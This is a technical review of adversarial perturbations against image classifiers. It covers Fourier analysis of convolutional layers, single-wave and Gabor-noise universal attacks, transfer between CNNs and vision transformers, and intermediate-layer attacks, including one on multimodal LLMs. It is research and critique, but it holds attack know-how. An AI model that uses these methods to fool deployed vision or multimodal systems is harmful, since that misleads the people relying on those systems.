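
Now let the input be a wave that completes $u$ full cycles along the row. Complex numbers can store a wave's height and position together, so the wave can be written as $x_j = \omega^{uj}$, where $\omega = e^{2\pi\sqrt{-1}/N}$. Then

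$$y_j = \sum_q w_q\, \omega^{u(j+q)} = \left(\sum_q w_q\, \omega^{uq}\right)\omega^{uj} = \hat{w}(u)\, x_j$$

The layer multiplies an input wave of frequency $u$ by one number, $\hat{w}(u)$, the kernel's Fourier transform at that frequency. The $N$ waves are perpendicular, and any input is a weighted sum of them, so they are singular vectors of the layer, with singular values $|\hat{w}(u)|$. This holds for any kernel, so training changes only how much the layer amplifies each wave.

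The kernel (1, −1) subtracts the value of the pixel to the right from each pixel. The table shows its effect on a row of four pixels, along with the amplifications for the kernel (1, 1) and for the two kernels applied in sequence.

| Cycles $u$ | Pattern | Output of (1, −1) | Amplification by (1, −1) | Amplification by (1, 1) | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
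| 1 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The kernel (1, −1) amplifies the alternating pattern most and removes the constant one. The kernel (1, 1) has the same singular vectors and the same set of singular values, but it amplifies the constant pattern most and removes the alternating one. Two convolutional layers therefore share singular vectors but may not be most sensitive to the same one.

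Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that, in a convolutional layer with several channels, each singular vector is a single wave multiplied by a learned mix of the input channels. In an image, the wave is a pattern of stripes with a horizontal and a vertical frequency. In the first layer, the mix of channels is a colour.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) extended it to stacks of convolutional layers with no nonlinear steps between them, including stacks with batch normalisation and those with a shortcut that adds the input to the output. With one channel, the stack's amplification of a wave is the product of the layers' amplifications of that wave. In the example, each of the two layers has a norm of 2, but together they amplify a wave by at most 2 instead of 4, and this maximum occurs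 at the middle frequency.

Small kernels also make networks more likely to be sensitive to the same waves. A kernel three pixels wide has only three weights in each row to set its response to every frequency, so the response cannot change abruptly from one frequency to the next. Tsuzuku and Sato trained layers with 3 × 3 kernels to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave, and found that they also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. Two networks can therefore both be sensitive to a wave even if their responses peak at slightly different frequencies.

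### Where the exact result breaks down

Real layers usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the Fourier result then does not hold exactly. The error can be small for large images. With a zero after the last pixel, the kernel (1, −1)'s largest amplification falls from 2 to 1.88 on a row of four pixels, but stays above 1.999 on a row of 224.

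Stride has a larger effect. A layer with stride 2 computes an output at every second position, where the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are identical. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that with stride $s$, each singular vector can combine up to $s \times s$ waves, in proportions that depend on the weights.

ReLU also mixes waves. For a small perturbation, it acts as a mask that deletes the change wherever a unit is inactive. If the units at the second and fourth positions are inactive, the alternating change (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), which is an equal mix of the constant and alternating patterns. Because the mask depends on the image, a deep network's response to a wave has to be measured rather than predicted from theory.

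### Single-frequency perturbations

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the idea by adding a single wave to all three colour channels of an image and checking whether the predicted class changed. This "single Fourier attack" needs only the network's predicted labels. They repeated it at each frequency on a batch of images and mapped the fooling rates.

They tested four convolutional architectures on five datasets of small images and chose the most effective frequency for each pair of network and dataset. The table gives the fooling rates in percent, with the rate for random noise under the same max-norm limit in brackets.

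| Dataset | Budget | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30/255 | 0.4 (0.1) | 90.2 (55.8) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30/255 | 12.5 (5.4) | 48.1 (11.4) | 83.7 (8.3) | 56.9 (12.6) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 30/255 | 64.9 (3.1) | 90.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.5 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 63.3 (5.0) | 82.3 (8.1) | 72.2 (6.8) | 50.7 (5.4) |
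| CIFAR-100 | 10/255 | 83.4 (13.0) | 93.7 (26.4) | 95.8 (25.9) | 72.3 (22.5) |

On both CIFAR datasets, one wave fooled every network on at least half of the images, but on MNIST three of the four networks were barely affected. The two zeros for VGG on SVHN are odd, and would occur if that network's training had failed and it predicted the same class for every image.

Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that LeNet and DenseNet were generally harder to fool because max pooling mixes the waves. This explanation is doubtful because VGG also normally uses max pooling, and DenseNet normally uses average pooling between its blocks.

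Changing one pixel by the full brightness range had almost no effect on any network. Comparing this change with the wave is reasonable on CIFAR images, where the wave had a Euclidean norm of about 1.5 and the pixel change at most 1.7. On ImageNet, the wave was more than 12 times as large as the pixel change, so the comparison means little.

On most datasets, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units was not strongly sensitive to any frequency. This supports the structural account, since such a network has no kernel that repeats across the image.

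For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato averaged the maps of four networks and picked one frequency for all of them. The table shows fooling rates in percent. The last row uses the best ready-made universal perturbation by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for each network.

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
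| One wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| One wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Sign of the wave, 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Best universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

A single striped pattern with no fitted pixel values thus came fairly close in effect to the perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had optimised. Random noise twice as large had less than half the pattern's effect. However, this is not quite a test of transfer, because the frequency was chosen using results from all four networks. A stricter test would be to choose the frequency using three networks and try the pattern on the fourth.

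The most effective waves on ImageNet had middle frequencies, and the networks were relatively resistant to very fine stripes. Universal perturbations for six networks, including VGG16, ResNet152 and GoogLeNet, had similar frequency profiles, which differed from those of random noise and ordinary photographs. On the smaller datasets, FGSM perturbations also concentrated at the frequencies each network was most sensitive to, which varied between datasets and architectures.

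### Gabor noise

A Gabor pattern is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$g(x, y) = \kappa\, e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)} \cos\left[2\pi\lambda(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the frequency of the stripes, $\theta$ their direction, $\sigma$ how quickly they fade and $\kappa$ their strength. Gabor noise is the sum of many such patches at random positions. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) made 1,000 of these patterns with random settings, without fitting them to any network. They added each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet images, with a max norm of 12 on the 0-to-255 scale.

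Their main measure, universal sensitivity, is the largest change in any of the network's outputs $f$, averaged over a set of images $X$:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \|f(x) - f(x+s)\|_\infty$$

where $s$ is the noise pattern. This is a property of the whole network, not of any layer. They also measured the fooling rate. The baseline was noise that moved every pixel value up or down by the full 12, so the Gabor patterns had no advantage in size. The table gives the median over the 1,000 patterns of each kind.

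| Network | Universal sensitivity, Gabor | Universal sensitivity, random | Fooling rate, Gabor | Fooling rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 31.8% | 11.8% | 34.9% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.7% | 19.3% | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| VGG-19 | 39.1% | 13.9% | 55.5% | 21.0% |

ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so a ranking of networks by sensitivity depends on the perturbation.

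The most effective patterns tended to be the same across networks, with correlations of at least 0.74. The ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 fooled it on about 70% of images, ResNet-50 on 51% to 53% and Inception v3 on 38% to 39%. A typical Gabor pattern fooled ResNet-50 on 47% of images and Inception v3 on 35%, so choosing patterns by their effect on VGG-19 added only three to seven percentage points on the other networks. Most of the effect came from using stripes at all. The stripes' direction made little difference to the fooling rate. Their frequency was only weakly related to the effect on Inception v3 and apparently unrelated to the effect on ResNet-50.

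Co and colleagues suggest that the noise exploits the first layer's filters, since networks trained on photographs learn first-layer filters that look like Gabor patterns. The patterns also resemble the edge-like singular vectors that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed for early layers. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure any layer's activations. Comparing the relative change in first-layer activations under Gabor noise and random noise would be an easy first check.

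### Whether the architecture or the data chooses the frequencies

The Fourier argument does not explain why trained networks favour similar frequencies. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) attribute part of this preference to small kernels. A filter that covers only a few pixels cannot pick out a narrow range of frequencies, so some of its response spreads to high ones.

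One study compared networks with small kernels, networks with kernels as large as the image, and "locally connected" networks, which have small kernels with different weights at each position. On CIFAR and SVHN, adversarial perturbations for the small-kernel convolutional networks contained the most high-frequency energy. The pattern was different on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have little useful high-frequency detail. The bias toward high frequencies therefore depends on both the architecture and the data.

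Another experiment used CIFAR-10 images with a signal hidden in one frequency band that revealed the correct class. The table gives the accuracy of three-layer linear networks trained and tested on these images.

| Network | No signal | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernels, shared weights | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small kernels, separate weights | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
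| Kernels as large as the image | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |

All three networks could use the low-frequency signal, but only the ordinary convolutional network made good use of the other signals. This supports an explanation that involves both the data and the architecture. If a dataset contains useful but faint high-frequency signals, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, convolutional networks are especially likely to learn them.

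Caro and colleagues found that perturbations fitted to individual images had higher frequencies for convolutional networks than for other architectures. This does not imply that the highest frequencies did the most harm, so it is consistent with the resistance to fine stripes that Tsuzuku and Sato found on ImageNet.

The shared sensitivity might instead come from the statistics of photographs. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split images into small blocks, added noise to one frequency at a time and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this sensitivity with how much each frequency varies within clean images. For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, the correlation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. If networks are sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in photographs, they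 could share sensitive frequencies even without convolutional layers.

The paper reports a strong correlation for ResNet-50 too, but it was strong only for colour (0.91 and 0.96). For brightness, which affected the loss far more, the correlation was 0.03. Image statistics therefore explain the transformer's profile much better than the ordinary convolutional network's. Liu and colleagues also found that noise at one model's most sensitive frequency brought little improvement on that model and did much worse on models with a different architecture.

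Training can also change which image frequencies a fixed architecture is most sensitive to. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trained a vision model on a schedule that starts with coarse image content. Compared with the standard schedule, this reduced errors from low-to-middle-frequency perturbations but made the model more vulnerable to middle-to-high-frequency ones.

Transformer-based models can also be more sensitive to some image frequencies than to others. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested two InternVL 3 models, whose image encoders are transformers, by adding noise of equal size to different frequency bands of images. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies to which the models had been most sensitive in a separate test.

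### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies each patch by the same learned matrix. This patch embedding is a convolution with stride 16, so each singular vector can mix up to 256 waves and the matrix can, in effect, favour any pattern within a patch. Fourier theory therefore gives little reason to expect a transformer's first layer to share sensitive directions with a convolutional network's. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a visible grid of patches in maps based on a transformer's input gradients, which suggests that the patch embedding also shapes the directions an attacker would follow.

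Convolutional networks and transformers seem to be vulnerable at different frequencies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the high frequencies from adversarial examples and then restored them step by step. With only low frequencies present, convolutional networks were about as accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images as on clean ones filtered the same way. As higher frequencies were restored, their accuracy on the attacked images rose to around 40%, then fell to zero. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones when only low frequencies were present.

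Adversarially trained convolutional networks also showed a gap at low and middle frequencies, so this pattern is not specific to transformers. The experiment tested each network only on attacks against itself.

If sensitivity to the same frequencies helps perturbations transfer, transfer should be weaker between convolutional networks and transformers than within each kind. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, concludes that adversarial examples do not easily transfer between the two in either direction. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, images made with a basic iterative gradient attack on ResNet-50 fooled three other convolutional networks 18% to 37% of the time and four transformers 8% to 16% of the time.

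The evidence is less clear for transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports results for TGR, an attack designed for transformers, with ViT-B/16 as the source model. The attack succeeded on 31% to 66% of images against other transformers and on 20% to 37% against convolutional networks without adversarial training. The ranges overlap because the attack succeeded less often against Visformer, a transformer that contains convolutional layers, than against two Inception networks.

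Better attacks can close much of the gap. One method in the benchmark randomly rescales an image's frequencies before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation does not rely on how the source responds to a particular spectrum. It raised success on the four transformers from 15–28% for the underlying attack to 51–76%. But shuffling and rotating blocks of the image worked about as well, at 54–89%, and the best method reached 91–97% without altering frequencies directly. The improvement may therefore come from averaging over varied versions of the image, which discourages patterns that work only on the source.

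*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) offers more suggestive evidence that low frequencies help attacks transfer. It searches for perturbations in the compressed code of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. These perturbations transferred well across architectures and had more of their energy at low frequencies than those from pixel-based attacks. However, the generator's decoder pushes perturbations towards low frequencies, so the low frequencies could be a side effect of the method and not the reason for its success. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove the high frequencies from an ordinary perturbation, rescale it to its original size and test whether it transfers better.

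Shifting a perturbation sideways by a few pixels would test the Fourier account more directly. A linear convolution with wrap-around edges and stride 1 amplifies the shifted copy exactly as much as the original, because shifting changes each wave's position but not its strength. If shared frequencies alone explained transfer, shifted perturbations should fool other networks about as often as the originals. If the fooling rate fell sharply, transfer would also depend on how the waves line up with the content of the image, which a layer's singular values do not measure.

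## Which layer's perturbation transfers best

If sensitivity at a layer explains transfer, perturbations that strongly disturb that layer should fool other models, and the layers that are easiest to disturb should give the perturbations that transfer best. Several groups have run experiments that bear on these predictions, though most were mainly looking for stronger attacks. They computed perturbations from one hidden layer of a source model at a time and counted the errors these caused in other models. The first prediction has held up fairly well, but the second has not.

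### Disturbance relative to an earlier attack

In 2019, Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, took an ordinary adversarial example $x'$ and looked for a new one, $x''$, that pushed the activations of a chosen layer further in the same direction. The pixel budget stayed the same. They measured the disturbance at each layer $k$ as

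$$\frac{\|a_k(x'') - a_k(x)\|_2}{\|a_k(x') - a_k(x)\|_2}$$

A value of 2 means the new example moved the activations twice as far as the original attack did. Like relative activation change, this ratio does not depend on a layer's scale, so its values are comparable across layers. Computing it requires only the source model.

Huang and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They aimed an attack at each layer in turn and plotted the disturbance it caused throughout the source network. Their rule was to choose the latest layer whose attack produced a peak in this plot, which in ResNet18 was the fifth of seven layers. They read a peak as a sign that the layer could be disturbed further in ways the original attack had missed.

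The rule picked the best layer in 19 of the 24 tested combinations of source, target and starting attack. In the other five, all with GoogLeNet as the source, the target's accuracy was 0.4 to 7.3 points higher than under an attack on the best layer.

This good record is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang and colleagues noticed the pattern in the same four networks they used to confirm it. For one starting attack, GoogLeNet's best layer was layer 3 and the rule picked layer 9, yet accuracy differed by at most 1.3 points. If transfer is nearly the same across many layers, a rule can do well even when there is nothing special about the layer it picks.

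The harm an attack did to the source network did not reliably predict the harm it did to other networks. One of the starting attacks, MI-FGSM, takes repeated gradient steps and carries over part of the gradient from earlier ones. With this starting attack, aiming at the chosen layer of ResNet18 raised that network's accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 11.3% but lowered the accuracy of the three target networks by 3.2 to 7.4 percentage points. The same thing happened with SENet18 as the source.

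Huang and colleagues explained the effect of depth mainly by the direction in which an attack changes a layer's activations. They built a single perturbation that fooled all four networks and compared it with an ordinary attack on ResNet18. The cosine between the two activation changes rose with depth, so the ordinary attack was a better guide in later layers. When they used the shared perturbation as the guide instead, transfer improved a lot for early layers and little for late ones. Some improvement was inevitable because they had built this guide using the target networks, but the larger gain in early layers fits their explanation.

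Transfer also fell again at the end of the network. The proposed explanation is that the source network's response becomes almost linear near the output, so an attack can fit that network's own decision boundary too closely. In a test of this explanation, three linear layers were added to the end of ResNet18, and transfer fell less steeply when a nonlinear step followed each added layer. This result is suggestive, but it comes from two versions of one network.

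Another variant of the attack could create a larger disturbance by following the original direction less closely. Even with the best balance between size and direction for each target, it lowered accuracy by only another 1.1 to 1.2 points.

### Class separability and the shift to model-specific features

Also in 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues moved one image's activations at a chosen layer towards those of an image from another class (*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*). On CIFAR-10, the best layer was deep in DenseNet-121 but in the middle of VGG-19. For each source network, the curve of attack success against depth had the same shape on both target networks. This suggests that it may be possible to choose a layer using the source network alone, although all the targets were convolutional networks trained on the same data.

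To explain the curves, Inkawhich and colleagues measured how well each layer separated the classes, comparing the average angle between the activations of two images from the same class with the average angle for two from different classes. The layers that transferred best separated the classes well, though they were not always the layers with the greatest separation. Their perturbations also tended to be smaller in pixel terms and to move images farther along the two directions in which clean images vary most. The researchers did not consider any of these results conclusive.

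The pattern changed on ImageNet. Early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 worked best, and no layer separated the classes well. The best layer still gave an 80.6% error rate on ResNet-50, compared with 47.8% for the strongest ordinary attack. But ResNet-50 assigned the attack's intended class to only 2.57% of images, compared with 2.25% for the ordinary attack. Separability may therefore matter for steering a model towards a particular class but much less for causing errors.

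Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced the single guiding image with small classifiers, one for each layer and class. Each classifier estimated the probability that a layer's activations came from its class, and the attack raised this probability for the chosen class. They redefined a layer's separability as

$$\text{steps to reach another class} - \text{steps to reach the image's own class}$$

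where a step is a very small attack on the image, and the image "reaches" a class once the classifier is, for example, 99.9% confident. Both terms are averages over images.

A layer is highly separable if an attack needs many more steps to make an image resemble another class than to make it a clear example of its own. VGG-19 had by far the least separable layers, and perturbations made using its best layer steered the target models to the chosen class only 2.3% of the time. The rate was 18% for ResNet-50 and 34% for DenseNet-121, which generally had the most separable layers. These results are some evidence against the idea that the most fragile layers transfer best. However, the comparison covers only three networks, and the attack used the same small classifiers as the measurement, so poor classifiers for VGG-19 would have lowered both its separability and its success rate.

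Inkawhich and colleagues proposed that features shift from task-specific to model-specific as a network gets deeper. In their view, earlier layers build features that any network needs for the task, and later layers adapt them to how that particular network produces its answer. The best layer for transfer would be the last one before the shift, where the activations already represent classes but are not yet specific to one model.

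As evidence, they compared the class probabilities from each layer's classifiers with the network's final output. Agreement was low in early layers and rose sharply after the best layer for transfer. But in any network, agreement must increase as layers get closer to the output. The result therefore shows roughly where the source network forms its decision, but not whether another network shares the features before that point.

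They recorded how much each attack raised the chosen class's probability at every layer of the target networks. Attacks on the source's last layer most affected the source's last layers, but not necessarily the target's. Attacks on the layers that transferred best had a large effect throughout both networks. Perturbations from VGG-19 raised the probability by at most about 40 percentage points at any target layer, compared with about 80 for the other two sources.

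These figures are nearly a test of the third of the four premises behind the layer account, that the target amplifies the same directions. The figures for the target's middle layers are the most useful, because a large effect near its output is almost equivalent to a successful attack.

Attacks on early layers caused many errors in the target models but rarely made them predict the attacker's chosen class. The best layer to attack therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts every error or only predictions of that class.

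### Attacks that only maximise disturbance

In another experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues made relative activation change the attack's objective. The attack moved one layer's activations as far from their clean values as the perturbation budget allowed, without using the image's class. They computed these perturbations on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-19.

The attack generally transferred better than one that only made the layer's activations look less like the correct class. With DenseNet-121 as the source, it narrowly beat every other attack tested. Its success still depended heavily on which layer was used.

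Adding disturbance to the attack that aims for a chosen class also helped. Across four pairs of source and target models, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the target predicted the chosen class 16–31% of the time, up from 7–18%. This supports the first prediction fairly directly, because only the attack's goal changed, not the layer.

However, an attack that maximises the disturbance to a layer partly works against itself, because it changes activations that count against the correct class as well as those that support it. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated how much each neuron contributes to the output. They multiplied the difference between the neuron's activations for the image and for a black image by the average gradient along the path between the two images. Their attack lowered the sum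 of these contributions.

The table gives success rates in percent with Inception-v3 as the source. NRDM is an earlier attack that maximises only the change at a layer. The defended network is an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several models.

| Attack | Goal | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2-152 | Defended Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Raise the loss at the output | 41.1 | 39.9 | 32.7 | 16.0 |
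| NRDM | Maximise the change at a layer | 61.3 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 9.8 |
| Neuron attribution | Lower the weighted contributions | 85.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 50.5 |

Maximising the change in hidden-layer activations worked better than attacking the output on the three ordinary networks, but worse on the defended one. A hidden-layer attack that also accounted for what each neuron does had much higher success rates on all four. Unless the two hidden-layer attacks used very different layers, how the activations changed mattered at least as much as how far they moved.

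### Early, middle or late layers

Zhang and colleagues also tried their attack at several depths of Inception-v3. Attacks on middle layers transferred best, while attacks on deep layers were most effective against Inception-v3 itself. They suggest that shallow layers have too little influence on the output and that attacks on deep layers overfit the source model.

Two later studies reached different conclusions. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) still attacked the output but added random noise to one layer's activations whenever it computed a gradient. The noise varied the gradient, so the perturbation relied less on the source model's exact responses. Adding noise at the first layer worked best in all four convolutional networks tested, with average success rates of 55% to 68% on the other models.

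In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce perturbations that changed the direction of attention features in two vision transformers. Both transformers had learned from unlabeled images, DINO by matching different views of an image and MAE by filling in missing patches. Transfer tended to rise with the depth of the targeted layer, then dropped at the last layer.

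| Study | What the attack does at the layer | Source | Best layer for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pushes an existing disturbance further | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Fifth of seven |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2019 | Moves activations towards another image's | DenseNet-121 | Late on CIFAR-10, early to middle on ImageNet |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2020 | Moves activations towards a chosen class | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Twelfth of 16 blocks |
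| Zhang and colleagues | Lowers weighted contributions | Inception-v3, ImageNet | Middle |
| Wang and colleagues | Adds noise while computing the gradient | Four convolutional networks, ImageNet | First |
| Wu and colleagues | Changes the direction of attention features | DINO and MAE, ImageNet | Near the end, before the last layer |

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "middle" layer. One of the "middle" layers that Zhang and colleagues recommend is the first of Inception-v3's 11 Inception modules, the blocks that make up most of the network, so it is quite early when counted in blocks. The ResNet-50 layer that Inkawhich and colleagues found best in 2020 is three quarters of the way through the network. The earliest layer they tested was the fourth block, so they never tried the first convolution, which Wang and colleagues found best in the same architecture.

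The attack's objective probably explains much of the rest. An attack that steers an image towards a chosen class needs a layer that already represents classes, but adding noise does not. Wang and colleagues found that noise reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks most when added to the middle layers and had little effect in the first and last ones. The first layer was among the least sensitive to noise but gave the best transfer, which is the opposite of what the second prediction implies. This may be specific to their method, since noise that ruins the network's predictions also ruins the gradient.

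Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results show another problem with explanations based on depth. Adding noise at the first convolution gave the highest average success rate, 61.9%. Adding it at the max pooling step shortly after gave the lowest, 46.6%, which is below the 55.6% they got without noise, even though the two points are almost equally deep. But they used the same strength of noise at every point, and batch normalisation and ReLU normally change the scale of the activations in between, so the same noise could be mild at one point and severe at the other.

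The best layer to perturb depends on the architecture, even when the method stays the same. In the four transformers that Wang and colleagues tested, it ranged from the first block in one network to well past the middle in another. Wu and colleagues found that transfer rates also differed between parts of the attention mechanism in the same layer, and that attacking the layer's full output worked worst.

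Training data and training goals also affect which layer's perturbation transfers best. When Inkawhich and colleagues switched from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the best layers of DenseNet-121 moved earlier. Transformers trained without labels don't learn to produce class scores, which may be why their features stay useful for transfer until almost the last layer.

The effect of the choice of target models is harder to judge. Inkawhich and colleagues found that it made little difference to the shape of their curves, but they tested only convolutional targets. Wu and colleagues averaged over 12 models, including transformers and a network with neither convolutions nor attention. A layer whose perturbations work mainly on convolutional networks would rank lower on that average than in tests on convolutional targets alone.

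### Unequal baselines

Success rates are riskier to compare between these papers than between layers within one paper. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tested more than a hundred attacks under shared settings, found that some did not beat established baselines, and concluded that some earlier comparisons may have been unfair.

A baseline's success rate can differ greatly between papers. With ResNet-50 as the source and Visformer as the target, MI-FGSM succeeded on 41.5% of images in the experiments by Wang and colleagues but on only 26.2% in the benchmark, although both used a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. This 15-point gap is larger than the 9 points that Wang and colleagues gained by adding noise. In the benchmark, their method improved on MI-FGSM by 21 points, so the baseline's strength can raise or lower a method's apparent value.

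The neuron-attribution attack's lead over MI-FGSM shrank from about 32 percentage points to less than one on a similar pair of models. Transferring from ResNet-v2-152 to Inception-v3, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 85.9% for their attack and 54.1% for MI-FGSM. In the benchmark, which transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the rates were 38.2% for the neuron-attribution attack and 37.4% for MI-FGSM. This is not an exact replication because the source networks differ.

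The ranking of methods can also reverse. Zhang and colleagues' attack beat FIA, an earlier attack that also weights activations by importance, on every pair of ordinary networks in their paper. In the benchmark, however, FIA did better on the convolutional network VGG-16 (71.2% to 61.6%) and worse on the transformer ViT (12.6% to 19.5%). Which attack looks better could easily depend on whether a paper tests only convolutional targets or only transformers.

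One benchmark result favours simply maximising the distance between clean and attacked activations. LTP, which trains a generator with this objective, fooled the transformers Visformer and Swin on 98.4% and 94.1% of images, while the generator from Wu and colleagues reached 66.1% and 53.1%. But the two generators learned from different source models, so we can't attribute the gap to the objective alone.

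The benchmark compares whole methods and does not isolate the effect of the layer. The curves within each paper are better evidence of that effect, provided that every layer is tuned equally carefully. Wang and colleagues' supplementary comparison does not meet this condition because it used the noise strength listed for their chosen layer on every layer of a network. Other layers might have done better with their own settings.

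### Disturbance within a layer and between layers

The experiments give reasonable evidence that, at a suitable layer, an attack that increases disturbance can transfer better than one that only targets the output. But the most easily disturbed layer is not necessarily the best one to attack. For example, raising the disturbance from 0.2 to 0.4 at one layer might raise the transfer rate from 50% to 60%, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 at another might raise the rate from 20% to 30%. More disturbance would help at both layers, but the more disturbed layer would be the worse one to attack, and the correlation between disturbance and transfer rate across all four results would be negative.

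A positive correlation between the disturbance in the source and the number of errors in the target can also mislead. Larger pixel changes tend to increase both, so the two would rise together even if the source and target had different sensitive directions. To rule this out, researchers have to compare perturbations of the same size in pixels.

Even then, a change in disturbance usually comes with a change in direction. Huang and colleagues came closest to separating the two by trying to enlarge a disturbance while keeping its direction. Their largest gains came when they started from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small perturbations. With ResNet18 as the source, the targets' accuracy fell from 84–91% to 42–57%. But such an attack may leave much of the pixel budget unused, so some of this gain probably came from larger changes to the image.

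In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues attacked models that process both images and text. To choose layers, they ranked each one by the cosine between the gradient it produced and the gradient from the final features of several source models, without measuring the size of the disturbance. Removing this step made the attack much less successful, but they did not compare their ranking with one based on disturbance size. Ranking by gradient agreement makes sense if gradient alignment drives transfer. However, the ranking uses only source models, so it cannot show whether an unseen target responds to the same directions.

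## Similarity between the layers of different networks

Layer sensitivity can explain transfer only if the target model has a layer that does a similar job to the source's sensitive layer and amplifies the same input directions. Researchers have good tools for finding layers that do similar jobs, but most of these tools compare how two layers arrange clean inputs, which is weak evidence of how the layers respond to small changes in those inputs.

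### How CKA compares two layers

Two layers can have different numbers of neurons, and a neuron in one network has no obvious counterpart in another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, avoids this problem by comparing the relationships between inputs. The researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through both networks and stores one layer's activations in a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The other layer's activations go in $Y$. After subtracting each column's average, the matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains a dot product for every pair of inputs, which is large when the layer responds to both in a similar way. Linear CKA is the cosine between $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. It can also be written as

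$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, notes that multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number or applying an orthogonal transformation $Q$ to them does not change it. Orthogonal transformations, such as rotations, reflections and reorderings of the neurons, preserve all distances. They leave the score unchanged because $(YQ)(YQ)^{\top} = YQQ^{\top}Y^{\top} = YY^{\top}$.

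Stretching some directions more than others changes the CKA score, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out. For example, if the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) pass through the layer diag(3, 0.5), the CKA between the inputs and the outputs is 0.73, even though the layer loses no information, since a later layer could undo the stretch.

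CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are few inputs. If two layers have $p$ neurons each and their activations on $n$ inputs are independent random numbers, the score is about $p/(p+n)$. With 4,096 neurons and 100 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.98. Real activations are correlated, which usually makes this inflation smaller.

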